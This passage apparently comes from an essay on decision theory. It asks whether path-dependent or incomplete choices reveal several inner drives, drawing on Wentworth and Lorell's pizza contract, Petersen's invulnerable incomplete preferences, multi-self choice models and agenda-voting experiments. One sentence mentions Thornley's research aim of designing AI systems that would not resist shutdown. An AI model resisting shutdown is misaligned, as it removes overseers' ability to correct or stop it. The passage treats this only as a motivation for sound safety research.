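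Four years later, after another researcher objected, Wentworth decided that part of his earlier argument was wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that drives with vetoes have an incentive to make contracts with each other, and that these contracts tend to turn them into a single utility maximizer.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the possible toppings as follows.

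| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David will get three chances to exchange whatever pizza they have for a randomly chosen one, and each can veto any exchange. John blocks exchanging mushroom for anchovy, and David blocks exchanging anchovy for pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Treating the pair's lack of preference as equal utility can't represent these preferences, because mushroom would then equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni.

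Before the first offer, John promises not to veto exchanges of mushroom for anchovy, and David promises in return not to veto exchanges of anchovy for pepperoni. Together they now rank every pizza, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. The deal resembles vote trading, in which committee members exchange support on different decisions.

This simple contract could be unfair. If there are many more chances to give up anchovy for pepperoni than to give up mushroom for anchovy, David loses a lot of anchovy and gets little back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw, made when John and David sign, that determines which of the promises take effect. They choose the probabilities so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. Such probabilities must exist because John's promise alone raises that chance and David's alone lowers it.

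Suppose John and David start with cheese and each of the three offers is equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. If both promises always take effect, anchovy becomes slightly less likely than before. The contract restores anchovy's original chance if John's promise always takes effect and David's takes effect with probability 7/9.

| Final pizza | Vetoes only | Both promises certain | Randomized contract |
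|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The randomized contract moves 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain.

The contract also removes an order effect. Suppose the only offers that matter are mushroom and anchovy. Under vetoes, John and David keep whichever comes first. Under the contract, they end up with anchovy in either order, because they will trade mushroom for anchovy but won't trade back.

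Wentworth and Lorell generalize from this example. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the system prefers one option to another but ranks neither of them against some third option. They claim that a randomized contract can then always shift some probability from the worse option to the better one, so the preferences are unstable. Preferences that aren't strongly incomplete amount to a utility function, possibly with ties. Drives that can make any contract they like should therefore keep making contracts until they act as one utility maximizer.

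Ties matter more for order effects than for Wentworth and Lorell's argument. In two cases out of nine, the random draw leaves David's veto in place, and John can still veto an exchange of pepperoni for anchovy, so David and John keep whichever of the two pizzas they get first. Wentworth and Lorell would call the pizzas tied and regard the reluctance to exchange them as unimportant in practice, but an experimenter would still see an order effect.

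Wentworth's original committee has the same problem. Pepperoni and mushroom are the only pizzas it doesn't rank, so its preferences aren't strongly incomplete and its members have no reason, on this argument, to sign a contract. The guest's drives are in the same position if each has a veto, because there is no exchange of snacks that all three want. Adding a slightly better version of one option can create a reason to sign. For example, the waiter might also offer pepperoni with a penny. Both members prefer this to plain pepperoni, but the committee ranks neither against mushroom, so a contract can make both members better off.

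### Limits of the contract argument

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. One is that the drives are inconsistently short-sighted. During trading, each drive considers only whether the next pizza is better than the present one, yet before trading, the same drives sign a contract purely for the sake of later results. This makes sense if something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets the preferences in advance, but less sense if the drives themselves negotiate.

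If the drives look ahead throughout, how much they value a pizza can also depend on what they expect to trade it for. Suppose each offer is for a specific exchange, and many vegetarians want to trade sausage for mushroom. John and David might then give up a pizza they like better for mushroom, hoping to trade the mushroom for sausage. How much they value mushroom depends on how many offers remain and how many vegetarians they expect to meet. Their contract would have to specify what to choose in each of these circumstances instead of a fixed ranking.

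Differing beliefs can also prevent an agreement. If John expects many offers of anchovy and David expects few, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. They could perhaps bet on the offers or insure each other, which would make other contracts possible, but Wentworth and Lorell leave this open. Even if John and David share beliefs, many contracts may benefit both, so they have to bargain over which one to adopt. If they cannot agree, the vetoes remain.

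Someone also has to enforce the contract. When the waiter offers anchovy, John would rather keep the mushroom pizza, so his promise is useful only if he can't go back on it. Two people can write the promise down and appeal to a third person to enforce it, but it is harder to see what would enforce a promise made by a drive, such as a taste for salt.

### Replies from Thornley and Petersen

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that wouldn't resist being shut down. His plan could fail if such systems tended to complete their preferences. He and Sami Petersen reply that an agent can keep its preferences incomplete without losing anything.

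Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. A diner with no preference between pepperoni and mushroom might trade hot pepperoni for mushroom, then mushroom for cold pepperoni, and end up with something worse than she had at the start. Thornley suggests she could protect herself with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up hot pepperoni, so she refuses the cold one and keeps the mushroom. The policy never requires her to act against a preference.

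The same policy produces path dependence in a single chooser without subagents. If this diner had started with mushroom and never had hot pepperoni, she could have accepted the cold pepperoni. Her response to the same offer, with the same pizza in front of her, depends on what came before.

Thornley replies that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. Suppose John and David have mushroom, and will get an offer of anchovy and then, only if they accept it, an offer of pepperoni. The veto leaves them with mushroom. A chooser that looks ahead sees that accepting the anchovy would let it get pepperoni, which is better than mushroom on both rankings, so it accepts without needing a contract. It can then keep the anchovy or take the pepperoni, and it still has no preference between them. A short-sighted chooser would never find out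 that it had missed the pepperoni, so the loss would give it no reason to change.

In the remaining case, where a far-sighted designer shapes a short-sighted chooser, Thornley accepts that completing the preferences can help, but only if the designer expects some situations more than others. Suppose choosing anchovy leads to an improved mushroom pizza half the time, and choosing mushroom leads to an improved anchovy pizza the other half. If the chooser picks mushroom with probability p, its probability of missing an improved version of the pizza it chose is p/2 + (1 − p)/2. This equals 1/2 for any p, so committing to one topping cannot lower it.

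Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes this defence. His chooser compares whole plans instead of single exchanges. At each point it considers the plans that are acceptable by its present preferences, and picks any of them that wasn't worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that a chooser following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

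Petersen's rule allows only a limited order effect. If the chooser can get mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni and knows it, the way the waiter arranges the offers might influence whether they pick anchovy or pepperoni, but they should never end up with mushroom. If an experimenter found that people still ended up with mushroom when they knew all the offers in advance, that would be evidence against the rule and for something like short-sighted vetoes.

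Petersen also considers whether a long series of choices might complete the preferences after all, a process he calls trammelling. He compares the chooser to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards one, we can predict which it will reach, but this doesn't show that it preferred that one. When unforeseen options turn up, earlier choices can restrict later ones to some extent. Petersen proves a limit to this for options that fall into groups, where the chooser can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. If there are n groups, the choice always stays arbitrary among at least n options.

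In a discussion below the post, Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the trammelling to the start, since a chooser that has adopted a plan will behave from then on as if it had complete preferences. Petersen answered that a chooser who takes one of two unranked options today may take the other from the same menu tomorrow, which someone with a strict preference would not do. Both points seem right. An arbitrary plan and a real preference can look identical within one session, so an experimenter would need to repeat the whole session to tell them apart.

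Petersen also remarked that his results don't rely on subagents. Combining several subagents can produce incomplete preferences, but a single agent may simply have them. So even if an experimenter could establish that someone's preferences were incomplete, concluding that the person has several drives would still require separate evidence.

### A bargain between two selves

Contracts concern future exchanges, but two drives might also bargain directly over what to pick from a menu. *Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) models this kind of bargaining to explain two well-known findings about choices between options that are good in different ways.

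Suppose someone is choosing between two equally priced flats. Flat A is near better schools and flat B is closer to work. One of her selves ranks flats by the journey to work and the other by the schools. Each self gives every flat a score equal to the number of available flats it ranks lower. The bargain selects the flat for which the lower of the two scores is highest. The selves can also find this flat by working down their lists from the top, one place at a time, until some flat has appeared on both.

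| Menu | Ranking by journey | Ranking by schools | Lower of the two scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, A | A, B | A 0, B 0 | A or B |
| A, B and C, which is worse than B in both respects | B, C, A | A, B, C | A 0, B 1, C 0 | B |
| A, B and D, which has the shortest journey and the worst schools | D, B, A | A, B, D | A 0, B 1, D 0 | B |

Adding C illustrates the attraction effect, in which an inferior option makes the option that beats it more popular. Adding D illustrates the compromise effect, in which an extreme option makes the one in the middle more popular. In typical experiments, people split about equally between A and B, but most pick B once either kind of third option is added. A fixed utility function can't explain this by saying that the new option breaks a tie, because if A and B have equal scores, they stay equal when another flat is added.

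The bargain also differs from a vote by points. If the selves added their scores, B would still win when C is available, with 3 points against 2 for A and 1 for C. But when D is available, all three flats would tie at 2 points, so there would be no compromise effect. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that judging each flat by its lower score is the only rule that produces both effects while meeting several other conditions, such as never selecting a flat when both selves prefer another.

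Both are effects of the menu, because the scores depend on which flats are available and how each self ranks them. An estate agent can therefore rearrange the list without changing the result. De Clippel and Eliaz partly build this in through neutrality, a basic condition of their model under which the bargain can't favour an option because of its label. They note that dropping this condition would allow for effects of list order. Their model therefore doesn't rule out that real drives would respond to position, but the bargaining wouldn't explain why.

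An agenda can still matter if it changes the menu at each step. Suppose the estate agent makes the client choose between B and C before he shows her A. Both selves prefer B, so C drops out, and the selves are then tied between A and B. If they had known about all three flats and bargained over them once, they would have chosen B outright under any agenda. The sequential choice violates Plott's path independence because the selves strike a new bargain over each reduced menu.

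The order in which the selves speak can also matter. De Clippel and Eliaz describe a procedure, analysed by another economist, that leads to the same kind of result. One self proposes a flat. If the other refuses it, that flat is ruled out and the self that refused proposes next. When only one flat is left, they take it. With A, B and D available, they settle on B whichever self begins. With only A and B, the self that speaks second gets its way, because it can refuse the flat it dislikes, leaving only the other. If the client saw a flat near the office first, and this prompted the self that cares about the journey to speak first, the client would end up with A, the flat with the better schools.

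Menu effects do not prove an inner bargain either. De Clippel and Eliaz cite a model by the economist Emir Kamenica in which some consumers know too little about a product and reasonably infer something about it from the range on offer. These consumers can show the same two effects even though each has only one set of preferences.

### When a bargain removes order effects

If the guest's drives reached a full agreement before the first offer, it would specify which snack to take from any set, so the order of the offers would not affect the result. The drives might agree on a ranking, as John and David do, or on chocolate one day and the apple the next. Successful bargaining therefore tends to remove order effects. It also hides the drives, since a committee with a complete agreement can be indistinguishable from a person with one utility function.

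Some bargains would still produce an order effect. If the drives start negotiating only once the guest is holding a snack, the drive that likes that snack best can hold out for better terms, because she keeps the snack if they fail to agree. That drive is the concern for health on Monday, when she starts with the apple, and the taste for salt on Tuesday, when she starts with the crisps.

Majority rule has a further problem when deals don't bind. Suppose the sweet and health drives agree on chocolate. The salt drive can then offer to support the apple, the health drive's favourite. The sweet drive can respond by offering to support crisps, the salt drive's favourite. The health drive can then propose chocolate again, and the sweet drive will accept. Every agreement leaves two drives with a reason to break it, so negotiation alone won't end the cycle.

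So an order effect may be compatible with inner bargaining that is late, piecemeal or unenforceable, but it is poor evidence that bargaining has worked. If the guest knows all the offers in advance, could commit herself to a plan, and still ends up with different snacks under different agendas, the more natural conclusion is that any drives she has still conflict.

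## Whether choices alone can reveal several drives

An experimenter usually sees only what the guest takes and what she refuses. Theories of drives derive choices from rankings and a rule for combining them. The experimenter has to infer the rankings and the rule from the choices, and very different theories can explain the same choices. Almost any behaviour fits a single utility function if its outcomes include enough history, or a set of drives if there are enough of them.

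### One score for every history

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth treats the same state as different states when it is reached through different histories, so that a committee whose members have vetoes can account for the choices. But with states split this way, a single utility function can account for them too.

His pizza committee keeps whichever of pepperoni and mushroom it gets first. We can treat each pizza as two states, one where the waiter brought it at the start and one where the committee gave up the other topping for it. A single maximizer that scores the first state 1 and the second 0 will refuse both swaps, as the committee does.

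The same method works for any series of accepted and refused offers. A state is now the complete record of what the guest has been offered and what she did. Each new offer leads to two longer records, one in which she accepts and one in which she refuses. The record that matches what she did scores 1 and the other scores 0. Neither record can arise from any other offer, so the scores never contradict each other, even if she pays a penny for each of a series of swaps that returns her to the option she started with.

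Wentworth leaves "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" unranked. Nobody can move directly between them, so if we ranked them, no choice could prove us wrong. By contrast, ranking pepperoni above mushroom led to a false prediction, but only because a waiter can offer to swap one for the other.

In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) makes a related criticism of explanations for why people tend to keep what they have. Behavioural economists usually let a person's preferences change with her possessions, which amounts to treating her as a different agent each time. Many properties of her preferences then cannot be tested, and nobody can judge whether a decision made her better off. Mandler instead proposes a single set of preferences that never changes but is incomplete.

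In a chapter of *Conflicted Individuals* based on joint work with Nicolas Gravel, Ferreira (2017) restricts the role of history by limiting how often a person's ranking can change. If the ranking can change before every choice, the theory fits any sequence of choices. If it can change only once, the choices before the change must fit one ranking and the choices after it another. The guest's choices over the two days pass this test, since she might have started to prefer apples on Monday night. But if she repeated Monday's choices on Wednesday, no single change could explain all three days.

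### Enough drives fit almost anything

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, ask how many rankings it takes to explain someone's choices from every possible set of options. The rankings explain the choices if, for each set, at least one of them puts the chosen option first. In effect, a single drive determines each choice, but which drive does so can vary from set to set.

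A single ranking can explain a person's choices exactly when any option chosen from a set is also chosen from every smaller set that contains it. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The guest violates it if she takes chocolate from the full tray, because she takes the apple when offered only the apple and chocolate. But two rankings can explain all her choices. The ranking chocolate, crisps, apple explains every choice except the apple over chocolate, and the reverse ranking explains that one.

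Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among N options. If b is any option that the person doesn't choose from the full set, each other option gets its own ranking, with that option first and b second. When she chooses something other than b, the ranking headed by her choice explains it. When she chooses b, at least one option is missing from the set, and the ranking headed by a missing option places b highest among those available.

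This result concerns sets of options, not the order in which they are presented. If the guest's choice from the same tray changes with the order of the snacks, N − 1 rankings may not be enough to explain her choices. N rankings are always enough, because we can suppose that each snack has a drive that ranks it first, and say that this drive was in charge whenever she took that snack.

As the number of options grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain shrinks to zero. It would therefore be informative if two rankings explained someone's choices from all 1,013 sets of two or more that ten snacks allow. But even then, the number of rankings might not be the number of drives, as several of Kalai and colleagues' examples illustrate:

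- A diner chooses chicken over steak, but steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. This takes two rankings, though she may have only one set of preferences and regard frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen.
- Someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With eight slices, this takes three rankings, though greed and politeness explain it better.
- A voter lines up the candidates from left to right and always picks the one in the middle. With a hundred candidates, this takes more than 40 rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two directly opposed rankings, which the voter tries to balance, may be a better explanation.

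The voter's case matters most for internal bargaining. A method that assumes that one drive decides each time will greatly overcount drives that compromise.

Drives can also combine their utilities instead of taking turns. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show that even if a researcher knows exactly how a person's selves combine their preferences, the model typically makes no testable predictions unless she also limits the number of selves. The number of violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives that a model can always explain in a pattern of choices grows linearly with the number of selves. In an earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) found that under an additional assumption, explaining each "mistake" generally takes at most five "reasons".

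The claim that the guest has several drives is therefore too vague to test. Before seeing the choices, the experimenter needs to say how many drives there are and how they settle a choice.

### What a limit on the drives rules out

Borah and Garg (2020), in *Torn between want and should*, model a person with two selves. Her should-self eliminates the worst option on the menu, and her want-self picks its favourite from the rest. A dieter choosing between a small cola and no drink goes without, because her should-self eliminates the cola. If the menu also includes a large cola, her should-self eliminates that instead, and she orders the small one.

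When there are only two options, the should-self in effect makes the choice, so the dieter's choices from pairs must follow a single ranking. The guest's choices form a circle, which rules this model out.

Three snacks allow 24 patterns of choice, because each of the three pairs offers two choices and the full tray offers three. The table compares the patterns that four theories allow. In the voting theory, three drives vote on two options at a time, in an order fixed in advance but unknown to the experimenter.

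| Choices from pairs | Choice from the full tray | Number of patterns | One ranking | Want and should | Majority vote | Two drives taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a ranking | The top option | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follow a ranking | The middle option | 6 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follow a ranking | The bottom option | 6 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Run in a circle | Any option | 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

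Two drives that take turns can produce every pattern of choices, while two drives with fixed roles can produce only half of them. The want-and-should model and the voting model produce the same patterns only where a single ranking could also explain the choices. An experimenter could therefore tell these two models apart, but could not yet rule out every rival. A diner with only one set of preferences can show the middle pattern if he infers something about the restaurant from seeing frog's legs on the menu, and noise can produce circular choices.

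A more flexible model is harder to test because it can fit more patterns of choice. In a 2007 experiment by the economist John List, 71 per cent of people gave away some money when they could only give or keep it, but only 35 per cent did when they could also take a dollar from the other person. A general version of Borah and Garg's model can fit this if the should-self eliminates the two least generous options in the original game but only one when taking is possible. In the basic model, the should-self always eliminates exactly one option.

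### Which choices voting on an agenda can produce

*A foundation for strategic agenda voting* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Masatlioglu, 2014) shows exactly what committees choose under two common procedures if their members vote with foresight. In the amendment procedure, the winner of each vote is put against the next option, as in the earlier votes between the guest's drives. In the successive procedure, members vote on whether to accept the first option, and if they reject it, they move on to the next.

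A voting rule gives the same results as the successive procedure, for some agenda, exactly when it meets three conditions:

- It selects any option that would beat each of the others in a majority vote.
- In any set, there is one option that wins every three-way majority cycle it belongs to. This is the option that comes first on the agenda.
- Any set can be divided into two parts so that choosing within each part, and then between the winners, gives the same result as choosing from the whole. This is Plott's path independence, but for one suitable division instead of all of them.

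The amendment procedure has three conditions of its own. First, removing an option that loses to all the others does not change the outcome. Second, the last option on the agenda never wins a three-way cycle, and the option that beats it does. Third, removing the options that lose to the last one does not change the outcome.

If the guest's three drives vote with foresight on the apple, crisps and chocolate, in that order, she gets the apple under either procedure. If the host swaps the last two snacks, the guest still gets the apple under the successive procedure, because it still comes first. Under the amendment procedure she gets chocolate, because crisps are now last and chocolate beats crisps.

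This comparison starts from known drives. Apesteguia and colleagues point out that their rules assign a result to every combination of voters' preferences and options, whereas theories of individual choice have only the options. A researcher can ask members of parliament for their rankings, or assign rankings to members of a laboratory committee, and then check the conditions. With the guest, the researcher sees only which snack the guest chooses.

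Pairwise choices alone can't refute majority voting. Ferreira cites a 1953 theorem by David McGarvey, which shows that a majority vote among enough rankings can produce any pattern of pairwise choices, circular or not. Testing for majority voting therefore requires comparing choices from pairs with choices from larger sets, as in the table.

Consistent choices also don't show that there is only one drive. Ferreira proves that a majority vote among different drives can produce any single ranking, even if each drive only divides the options into good and bad. For example, a guest might have one drive that wants chocolate and is indifferent between crisps and an apple, and another that objects only to the apple. Whenever one drive is indifferent, the other decides. The guest will always rank chocolate first, crisps second and the apple third, and no choice among these snacks will reveal that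 she has two drives.

When two plausible theories predict the same choices and the difference between them matters, Ferreira considers using other evidence, such as interviews, surveys and psychological tests. He warns that people may misremember how they reached a decision, or lie about it.

### A switching cost that looks like a veto

John and David's pizza committee seemed to need two members because no utility function fits its preferences if we count every refusal as a tie.

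They do fit a single chooser with a switching cost, which is the minimum gain she requires before giving up what she has. Suppose she scores mushroom at 0, anchovy at 0.6 and pepperoni at 1.2, and her switching cost is 1.

| Exchange | Her gain | With a switching cost of 1 | John and David with vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom for anchovy | 0.6 | Refuses | John refuses |
| Anchovy for pepperoni | 0.6 | Refuses | David refuses |
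| Mushroom for pepperoni | 1.2 | Accepts | Both accept |

She also refuses all three exchanges in the opposite direction, as John and David do. If she scores cheese at −2 and sausage at 3, she matches them on all five pizzas. If neither she nor the committee looks ahead, no sequence of single offers can distinguish them. She will show the same order effect, keeping whichever of mushroom and anchovy she gets first.

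A constant threshold produces a pattern of preferences that mathematicians call a semiorder. Duncan Luce introduced the term in 1956 to describe the preferences of choosers who don't notice small differences. A person can't taste one extra grain of sugar in coffee but can taste the difference that many grains make. Similarly, the woman with the switching cost ignores each of two small improvements but accepts the two combined.

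### A test with four options

A committee with vetoes can produce a pattern of choices that no constant switching cost can. Suppose the options are double pepperoni (a), single pepperoni (b), double mushroom (c) and single mushroom (d). One member cares only about getting as much pepperoni as possible, and the other only about getting as many mushrooms as possible.

The committee accepts both upgrades, a in place of b and c in place of d. It refuses a in place of d because the mushroom lover would be worse off, and it refuses c in place of b because the pepperoni lover would be worse off.

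If a single chooser with utility u and switching cost s did the same, accepting the upgrades would require

u(a) − u(b) ≥ s and u(c) − u(d) ≥ s,

while refusing the other exchanges would require

u(a) − u(d) < s and u(c) − u(b) < s.

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives u(a) + u(c) − u(b) − u(d) ≥ 2s. Adding the second pair gives u(a) + u(c) − u(b) − u(d) < 2s. The two results can't both be true, whatever the scores and the switching cost.

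The test also works if the improvement the chooser requires before she trades varies from pizza to pizza. For example, she may find it harder to part with mushrooms than with pepperoni. Each pizza she gives up in an accepted exchange is also one she would give up in a refused exchange, so the required improvements add up to the same total on both sides. The same is true of any extra improvement she requires that depends only on the pizza she receives. Preferences with thresholds of this kind are called interval orders, and in 1970 the economist Peter Fishburn proved that the four-option pattern is the only one they exclude, at least among a finite number of options.

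A constant cost excludes one more pattern. Suppose the committee trades single pepperoni for double and double for triple, but refuses to trade single pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for triple pepperoni. If the committee were a single chooser, the two accepted trades would mean that triple pepperoni scores at least 2s more than single. But the two refusals would mean that mushroom scores less than s more than single, and triple less than s more than mushroom, so triple would have to score less than 2s more than single. This test is weaker, because a single chooser with a different cost for each pizza could produce the same pattern.

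Real choosers don't always respond to the same offer in the same way, so an experimenter should make each of the four offers many times. If the chance of accepting depends only on the gain after the switching cost, and rises with it, a single chooser can't accept both upgrades more than half the time and both of the other exchanges less than half the time.

A switching cost that depends on the pair of options can explain these choices without a second drive. In the example, the chooser accepts exchanges that keep the same topping and refuses those that change it. She might need a gain of 1 to replace one pepperoni pizza with another, but a gain of 5 to go from pepperoni to mushroom. *Rational Choice with Category Bias* develops a model along these lines. A person first finds the best available option of the same kind as the one she owns. That option becomes her reference point and limits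 what else she will consider, and she then uses a single utility function to pick the best of what remains. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, also combine one utility function with constraints that depend on what the person starts with. Models like these can reproduce all four responses.

An experimenter could make this explanation harder to defend by choosing options whose obvious kinds, such as food and drink, don't match the drives. Suppose the guest has one drive for taste and another for health. Holding crisps, she accepts a milkshake, which tastes better and is no less healthy. Holding tomato juice, she accepts a kale salad, which is healthier and tastes no worse. But she refuses to exchange the juice for the milkshake or the crisps for the salad. She therefore accepts the exchanges between food and drink and refuses those within each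 kind, which is the opposite of what a reluctance to switch kinds would produce. A critic could still say that the relevant kinds are "treats" and "healthy things", but would then need separate evidence that the guest sorts the options this way.

Even a clear result would show only that the guest's preferences are incomplete, and as Petersen remarked, incomplete preferences don't require subagents. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler describes people who are "of several minds" about a trade-off because the goods don't provide different amounts of a single benefit. He doesn't take this as a sign of irrationality.

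Choices among four options also can't show that there are more than two drives. A theorem that the mathematician Toshio Hiraguchi published in the 1950s implies that a veto committee of two can represent any consistent preferences among up to five options. With six, a third member may be necessary. But a veto committee of any size that decides one exchange at a time can't return to an option it has traded away, so the theory remains testable even without a limit on the number of members.

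### What each account predicts

Since one set of choices can fit many accounts, an experimenter learns more by changing the conditions and seeing how the choices change. The table below gives each account in its simplest form. "Noise" means new random error in each comparison, "majority" means sincere voting among drives whose preferences form a cycle, and "contract" means a complete agreement that the drives make before the first offer and can enforce.

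The host might strengthen a drive by making the guest hungrier for salt. If she has only one set of preferences, this raises her scores for salty snacks. If her drives have vetoes, the added hunger matters only if it changes how a drive ranks the snacks, because a weak objection blocks an exchange as well as a strong one. If her drives have a contract, a stronger drive might demand better terms, possibly on a different choice. That would be closer to evidence of bargaining than an order effect is.

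| Account | Reverse the order | Show all options again at the end | Add a delay between offers | Change an irrelevant number | Strengthen one drive | Announce later choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Probabilities shift by an amount that her values determine | Order effect disappears | No change | No change | Its favourite becomes likelier in every order | No change |
| Memory | She forgets different options | Order effect disappears | Order effect grows | No change | Its favourite gains if she remembers it | Order effect shrinks if she can see a list |
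| Anchoring | Judgements move towards the new first option | Order effect may remain | No firm prediction | Choices move with the number | Its favourite gains, but the anchor still pulls | Little change |
| Switching cost | The new first option gains | She exchanges only if the gain covers the cost | No change | No change | She exchanges once the gain covers the cost | Order effect may shrink if she plans ahead |
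| Majority | The new last option wins | No stable choice | No change | No change | No change unless a vote changes | With foresight, an earlier option wins |
| Veto | The new first option gains | She exchanges only if no drive loses | No change | No change | No change unless its ranking changes | With foresight, she avoids options that are worse for every drive |
| Contract | No change | No change | No change | No change | New terms may favour it, perhaps on another choice | Drives can agree in advance, which removes the order effect |

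## Agenda effects in real committees

Committees are the benchmark for inner conflict because their members, unlike the supposed parts of a mind, don't have to be inferred. An experimenter can pay members to prefer different outcomes and can often see how each one votes. That makes it easier to tell whether the agenda affects the outcome through the voting procedure alone or through deals between members.

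### The flying club

The best-known case began in a large flying club. Its members included Michael Levine and Charles Plott, whose path independence condition appeared earlier. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how the club had to choose the number and types of aircraft in its fleet. Preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. They were to meet once and decide by majority vote.

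Levine and Plott designed a club's voting agenda to get the fleet they preferred. Members voted on groups of fleets in turn, adopting or eliminating a whole group at a time, rather than comparing complete fleets. The club bought the fleet the agenda was meant to produce.

An agenda-setter can also get the outcome he wants because most members already prefer it. Levine and Plott therefore used a questionnaire after the meeting to reconstruct how a majority would have ranked the fleets. But the club met only once, so nobody knows what the same members would have chosen that evening under another agenda.

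### Three ways to vote on a group of options

In Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, the agenda is a way of grouping the options, and its influence comes from how people vote between groups. A member might use any of three rules:

- vote for the group that contains her favourite option;
- vote against the group that contains the option she likes least;
- vote for the group whose options are worth more to her on average.

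Suppose five members are choosing between a small, a medium and a large fleet. Two of them rank the fleets small, medium, large. Two rank them large, medium, small. The fifth ranks them medium, small, large. The medium fleet would beat either of the others by three votes to two.

Suppose a club is choosing between a small, medium and large fleet, and each member votes for the group of options that includes their favourite. If the chair first asks "small, or something bigger?", the bigger fleets win, and medium then beats large. Medium also wins if the chair first asks "large, or something smaller?" But if the chair first asks "medium, or one of the other sizes?", medium loses by four votes to one. Small then beats large, even though a majority prefers medium to small.

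The result also depends on how members decide their votes. If all five avoid the group containing their least favourite option, they choose the medium fleet unanimously. If they compare the average scores of the groups, the result depends on how much the four members who favour an extreme fleet like the medium one. Suppose each of these four scores her favourite at 10 and her least favourite at 0. The two extreme fleets then average 5, so she votes for the medium fleet if she scores it above 5 and against it if she scores it below 5.

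These five members disagree only about size, so pairwise votes would give the same result in any order, but a top-down agenda can still change the result. So even drives that disagreed only about portion size could produce an agenda effect if the host asked about groups of portions.

The small fleet wins only if the members don't think ahead. The two who want a large fleet could work out that rejecting medium leads to small, which they like least, and vote for medium instead. Levine and Plott's model assumes that nobody votes strategically. Members would need to know a good deal about each other's preferences to do so, and they could hardly have coordinated their votes at a single meeting with hundreds of possible fleets.

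Levine and Plott also ran several series of laboratory experiments, in which they paid each member according to the option the group chose. They therefore knew everyone's preferences and could design agendas to lead the group to particular options. Not every group chose as predicted, but the agenda strongly influenced the results. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* claims only that control by agenda is possible "within a range of circumstances", whose limits were unknown.

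These experiments had severely restricted conversation, and several theories implied that the agenda would matter less if members could talk more freely. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (Cohen, Levine and Plott, 1978) tested this with a design that made group discussion easy. The agenda was still the predominant factor in the outcome, so being able to talk is evidently not enough for a committee to overcome an agenda through bargaining.

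Differing preferences and simple voting rules are enough to explain the agenda's power in these committees, without any bargaining. The members vote on groups of options and accept the result. If a person's drives combined their preferences in the same way, that person could show large agenda effects without any drive making a concession.

### Foresight without a deal

Strategic voters can be just as vulnerable if the agenda-setter can choose each proposal as voting proceeds. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes one proposal at a time, tailoring each to the policy currently in force. In the model, the setter and the voters all think ahead, and none of them can make binding promises.

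In their example, a legislature has four possible policies. The setter ranks them W, X, Y, Z. The first of three voters ranks them Z, W, X, Y; the second ranks them X, Y, Z, W; and the third ranks them Y, Z, W, X. The policy in force is Z, and the setter has three rounds. She proposes Y, then X, then W, and a majority approves each proposal.

To see why, we can start from the last round. If X is in force, the first and third voters prefer W, so W passes. If Y is in force, the setter proposes X, and the first and second voters pass it. In the middle round, with Y in force, the final outcome is therefore W if the voters accept X, and X if they reject it. The first and third voters prefer W, so they accept X. The voters face the same choice between W and X in the first round, because rejecting Y would let the setter move from Z to Y and then to X.

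All three voters prefer Z, the policy they started with, to W. They end up with W even though each vote is sensible given what will follow. If they could bind themselves to reject every proposal, they would keep Z.

If the setter had to fix her proposals in advance, the best she could get in this example would be X. Ali and colleagues prove that a setter who can improvise always gets her favourite policy, given enough rounds, exactly when the preferences are "manipulable". Preferences are manipulable when, for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer.

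The example suggests one sign that bargaining within an individual has failed. Suppose a host could lead a guest to a snack that all her drives liked less than the one she started with, even though she foresaw his strategy. Her drives might each be voting intelligently, but they would not be making effective agreements. Drives with vetoes could avoid this outcome by refusing the first exchange that led to it.

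### Trading votes without a contract

Committees can also show order effects that do come from bargaining. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) reports an experiment in which three people vote on three proposals, one after another. Each proposal gives six points to one member and takes two points from each of the others. The committee can pass all of the proposals, some or none. Everyone knows the payoffs and the order.

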